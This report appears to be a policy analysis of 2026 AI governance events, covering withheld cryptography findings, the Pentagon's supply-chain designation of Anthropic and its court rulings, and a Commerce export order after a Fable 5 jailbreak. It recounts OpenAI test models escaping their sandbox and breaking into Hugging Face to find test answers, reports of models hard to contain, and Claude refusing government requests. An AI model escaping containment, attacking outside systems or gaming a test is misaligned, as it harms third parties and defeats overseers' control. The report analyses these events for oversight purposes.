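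The terms of outside review have improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for any redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Such disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion when important evidence is missing.

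The declaration had little visible effect on Anthropic's work. Yang Liang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that the November 2 filing already ruled out plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Neither step required the company to slow down.

### A warning that withholds the evidence

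On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum encryption standards.

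Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication was safe. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explained that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A claim to have sped up a theoretical attack takes more work to check, because even if a computer verifies the proof, experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

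The public could do neither with the December findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the problem, but the public still depends on a few officials to learn how serious it is, and American officials had described it in two ways on December 2. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, on its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true if the threat is serious but will take time to develop, though nobody had said so clearly.

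Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the case of the research threshold. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and defenders don't need the name to follow the advice, which is to switch to the new standards as soon as possible. The companies also took on extra work by moving their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their case is weaker because they gave no date for publishing the details. Security researchers who report a flaw in a product commonly set a deadline after which they publish, and a similar deadline here would eventually let outsiders judge whether the alarm was proportionate.

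### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and from the statement and technical report OpenAI later published.

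| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline. Cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | The models break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. It has told law enforcement but does not know whose model was responsible. |
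| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data. |
| July 19 | A further alert at OpenAI prompts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were involved and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. |

Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in and call it a security incident. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but by then the break-in had been over for six days and public for three. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the activity to the break-in, and told the public the next day.

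The more serious delay came earlier. On June 27, two weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, OpenAI staff already knew that models in the test were behaving unexpectedly, but nobody with the authority to stop the test recognized what this meant. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the activity after the July 5 alert. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues had warned about this gap between detection and escalation. A company that is slow to recognize a danger can do as much harm as one that conceals it, though nothing in the published record suggests that anyone hid the warning for commercial reasons.

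Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16. OpenAI's statement of July 21 and its updates that month mention outside advisers, the affected companies and the maker of the faulty software, but no report to a public authority. California later took the position that the breach fell below its reporting threshold. The public therefore learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. A hospital or a small manufacturer might not have noticed the attack or published anything about it.

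OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" but at first gave few details. Executives at other AI companies demanded more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*). Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, which gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason for caution (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In a full technical report on August 26, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day.

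By then OpenAI had in effect issued an emergency order against its own model. Within about a week of finding the link, it had halted work on the model, locked away the weights and restricted researchers' access to them. No American official had clear power to order these steps, because the accident was domestic. The case is a good argument for leaving the first response to the company, which can act within hours, but not for letting the company alone decide when a response is needed.

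### The outages of November

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, separate technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After the summer's events, many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were connected. Microsoft also denied that AI had caused its outage.

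Restraint was right on that evidence. Blaming an AI attack would have given officials an argument for emergency measures against a model that had done nothing. The denials still deserve some caution, because they came from the organizations that had failed, and Hugging Face's experience shows that it can take days to learn whose model is behind an attack.

AI contributed indirectly. Organizations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI models had found, and hasty repairs can break systems. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to a hasty repair. Few people would call that an AI incident, since no model malfunctioned or attacked anything. Still, warnings about dangerous models can cause harm, and a company that announces thousands of new flaws does not have to bear it.

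### Marketing and commercial pressure

People who distrust the companies' warnings point out that calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell the AI tools that a worried organization would buy. OpenAI also used its statement on the Hugging Face break-in to encourage other defenders to apply for access to its models. On September 1 it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest capabilities to trusted testers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public, according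 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These facts give the companies a motive to exaggerate, but a profitable warning can still be true. Software makers could confirm the flaws that Mythos Preview found, a British agency confirmed the cryptographic discovery, and Hugging Face really was hacked. Of the companies' major warnings, the 2019 warning about GPT-2 looks the most exaggerated in hindsight, and OpenAI had much less to sell then than it does now. Still, exaggeration may be harder to catch than concealment, because an accident can reveal a hidden danger, while outsiders can't easily disprove a claim about a model they aren't allowed to use.

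The opposite suspicion is that companies keep quiet about dangers because raising an alarm would cost them money. In November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

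Her sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to call a reporter. Two dozen sources can't show what most employees at two large companies believe. But they were probably not advertising for their employers, because many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and those who spoke may have been arguing against their financial interest as well as risking their jobs.

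Both companies disputed the suggestion that they put profit first. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in what it told investors. Documents for investors are fairly good evidence on both points, because a company can be liable for misleading statements in them and has less reason to claim that it will accept costs it does not intend to bear.

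The two suspicions are compatible because they concern different claims. A company gains if customers believe its models are powerful, and also if regulators and investors believe it has them under control. One would therefore expect it to talk more readily about what attackers could do with its models than about its own failures to control them. The events of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. The companies announced their models' hacking skills promptly and often, whereas OpenAI took more than a month to give a full account of its escaped models and Anthropic rounded its research acceleration down. But Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed the gap in its classifiers, and both companies let outside evaluators in.

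Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Some people at the companies think they should keep their strongest models for internal use. This looks like a sincere precaution, because it would protect the public from misuse by customers and reduce the companies' sales. But a company that stops releasing models also has fewer occasions to publish test results, so outsiders would have to learn what its models can do from embedded evaluators, employees willing to speak and the victims of any accident.

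## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the company's products removed from the department's systems. Two federal courts have since reviewed the declaration and disagree about whether officials used a security power to punish a critic.

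### From a contract term to a security label

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded terms that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

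On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

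The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later (the courts give different dates), the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

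### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar purposes but different definitions. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant defects in military systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
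|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, an intelligence risk assessment, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay for an urgent security interest |
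| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit under the 2018 act, as Lawfare explains, and no other court may review a decision made under section 4713. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and on March 9 it filed its petition in Washington and a complaint in San Francisco, where it also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

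In the first rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

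### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without that motive.

Much of Lin's evidence came from the department's own memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under similar restrictions for two years, and during that time it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The government also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took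 this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms.

Michael's technical argument also failed. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses swore that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

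Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress was concerned with covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could obviously have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

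The department's continued pursuit of Anthropic's products also weakened its case. Besides Michael's email, Lin cited talks between the company and the White House about Mythos, and news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. She thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. This is a strong argument against Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose models might contain backdoors, since the government would be unlikely to ask such a company to help secure its software. It is a weaker argument against the milder worry that Anthropic might refuse a request, because an agency can sensibly use a model to find flaws in its own code and still not want soldiers to depend on its supplier. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also consistent with this worry, because a supplier's unreliability matters most when the customer can't easily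 replace it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The ban on contractors is the clearest case of overreach, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Hegseth still did not withdraw the order. Before Lin blocked it, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

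### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Henderson's dissent

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk in Claude. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

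The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

This reading made the technical evidence less important. In April the court had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker wrote that if the judges read the record as Lin had, the technical case for this designation would fail too. But the majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. The company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges wrote that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The department could avoid unwanted changes by never updating Claude, but its model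 would become increasingly outdated.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, an honest refusal to permit certain uses does not qualify. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not address the free speech question, as Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes.

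The majority has a good textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in 2010 and presumably meant something different. But Henderson is right that a definition that ignores motive could cover most of the department's suppliers, because nearly every software company limits what its product will do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

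### Where the courts differ

One designation fell and the other survived because the statutes behind them differ. The courts do not contradict each other on this point, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin also largely agree on what happened but weigh it differently. Both discussed an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.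 The D.C. Circuit also counted Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence of risk. Lin examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin disagree mainly about motive. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin reasoned that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for years without trouble and suffered only after it criticized the department in public. The timing can't settle the disagreement, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the department in the same statement, on February 26.

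The D.C. Circuit's chronology is good evidence that the department was not punishing Anthropic for its general views on regulation. It is weaker evidence against Lin's narrower finding that officials punished the company for publicizing this dispute, since Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons. Lin could also consider the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond what the department needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion, which is easier to explain as a response to a lost contract.

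Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to defer to the department on national security. Both courts accepted that they owed it some deference, but Lin still expected a record showing that officials had considered alternatives, whereas the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. The courts also disagreed about advance notice. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping it, and thought Anthropic could have readily corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology. The D.C. Circuit accepted the need for speed and called any error harmless, because Anthropic had a chance to respond after March 19 and the department rejected its arguments on June 3. That history partly supports the D.C. Circuit, but Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and officials are harder to persuade after they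 have done that than before they have decided.

### What is in force

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result.

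The section 4713 designation remains in force for now, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and also ruled against the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. While her ruling stands, other agencies may buy from Anthropic, and defense contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

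Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26 directs California officials to review federal supply-chain-risk designations independently, so that the state can keep buying from a company whose designation they find unjustified. The order governs only California's purchases and can't lift a federal exclusion. A second review is still useful, because many buyers would otherwise copy the federal decision without looking at the evidence. But California is not neutral, since Anthropic is based there, and state officials may not be able to see classified evidence.

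### From unreliable suppliers to dangerous models

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely and objected that Anthropic might get in the way. It did not claim that Claude was too capable to be safe. Officials who designate a model as dangerous because of its capabilities would normally start from a test that other evaluators can repeat. Michael's claim that the department could no longer trust Anthropic was a prediction about the company's behavior, which no laboratory could check. Judges may find a capability designation easier to review in that respect.

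In other respects, judges may find it harder to detect an ulterior purpose in later cases. This case shows that they can sometimes do so, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media in insulting language, and the government filed its entire administrative record in public. Even so, the two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive. An official who wanted to punish an AI company could cite a classified test result and say nothing in public, which would leave a judge with much less evidence.

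Congress could not solve this problem by copying the word "adversary" into a law on dangerous models, because a well-meaning developer can also build a model that helps people make weapons. The D.C. Circuit's principle that motive is irrelevant therefore makes more sense for dangerous capabilities than for contract disputes. But a law that ignores motive also removes the limit that decided the section 3252 case, so Congress would need another limit, such as a duty to apply the same test to every comparable model. Under that duty, Pentagon officials would have had to explain why they had singled out Anthropic after conceding that its technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

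One lawsuit also can't show how often officials misuse security labels. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts and was willing to lose a large customer. A supplier that gave in to the same threat would have kept its contract and left no court record.

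## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the approvals that followed

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market, the first time it had done this to a model people were already using. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign adversaries. It lifted the order on June 30. By then, officials were also negotiating with OpenAI over the release of its next model. Critics on the left and right soon argued that the United States now had a licensing system for AI that Congress had never passed.

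### How an export rule shut down two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which its Bureau of Industry and Security uses to regulate exports of civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that could also have military uses. The bureau usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. The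 bureau had often sent such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but the government did not publish it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it four days later. Lutnick cited two powers. One is a regulation on technology that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had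 never used the second power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

The first power is a poor match for how Lutnick used it. It concerns a few countries' intelligence services, but he also cut off the citizens of American allies and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The ban reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a French colleague at the next desk has exported it to France. The rule exempts permanent residents, but it covered Anthropic's other foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have repaired the safeguards.

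American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A Canadian student logging in from Boston could have put the company in breach, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality. Anthropic might then be able to block only foreigners under a future order, but Americans would have to prove their identity to use a chatbot.

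Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. This makes the letter useful in an emergency, but it also excludes the officials most likely to notice a mistake. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), pointing out that the 2018 act requires consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler's answer applies to the letter, but it doesn't explain why the second power Lutnick cited required no consultation or public notice.

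### Whether using a model counts as an export

A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on a server, so it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has exported.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A control on weights would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees but almost none of its customers. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

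The model's answers might also count as controlled "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That reading could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify banning a French accountant from asking about a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter also named the two models, not any category of answer.

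The order therefore depends on the theory that access to a model is an export. The bureau's statements mostly contradict this. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of technology, and that potential access is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

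The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. The comparison is a good legal argument, but it is less reassuring as policy because distillation may transfer a good part of a model's ability.

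Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that foreign users gain access to a capability, not possession of a technology. A foreign agent who can use a model to attack a power grid has little need for the model's weights. That is a strong reason for Congress to regulate remote access, but it doesn't show that Congress had already done so.

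No court settled the question in June. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the act. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge little to decide. No judge has approved the government's legal theory, but the government could still use it against another model.

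### Two accounts of one Friday

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave its account in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed export controls, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks said a flaw that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be called anything but serious. He denied that the controls had any link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

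Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that AI developers could hardly release anything if one narrow flaw were enough for a recall.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the timing from sources on both sides. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night with a report by its researchers. At least five other companies also called. An official said the government then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at about 5:20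 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Neither side disputes that a flaw existed or that Anthropic kept the model running until the letter came. The charge that it refused to *fix* the flaw is weaker, because a company can do little in a few hours about a problem nobody has described to it. Officials saw a "lack of seriousness" in the company's response. Anthropic might have avoided the order by pausing Fable 5 over the weekend while it studied the report, which would have been reasonable for a company that advertises its caution.

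The two sides also judged the danger differently. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained. Its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, so a person can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Officials seem to have looked at what the model could do without the filters. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming until someone shows how much a user can obtain through it.

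Most of the technical evidence that has since become public favors Anthropic. The company ran the same tests on eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, not the demonstration of an exploit.

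Semafor reported that the order came partly because the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit Lutnick's legal ground, foreign military intelligence, much better than the flaw in Fable 5 does. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the flaw, and the government has published nothing to support the suspicion.

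### The price of getting the models back

The department lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". He also wrote, without explaining what this meant, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

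Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion accurately, the department's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had justified the order. Strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, but CAISI's opinion makes the haste of June 12 harder to defend.

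Anthropic also made four public commitments:

- Government evaluators will get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand to help.
- The company will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
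- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years before the order. The public can't tell which promises officials demanded and which the company volunteered. Either way, Anthropic made them after losing its two newest products for more than two weeks and while preparing to sell shares to investors, who would not have liked an open-ended fight with the government.

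Anthropic has also begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The scale would have helped in June, because both sides could have tested over a weekend how far the bypass went beyond existing tools. By Anthropic's results, Amazon's finding would score low on that measure. But developers are writing the standard by which officials may later judge them, so the government should at least run the comparisons itself.

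HSF Kramer concludes from the episode that cooperation may serve companies better than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a single client, but if every developer follows it, judges will never decide whether the government has the power it used.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

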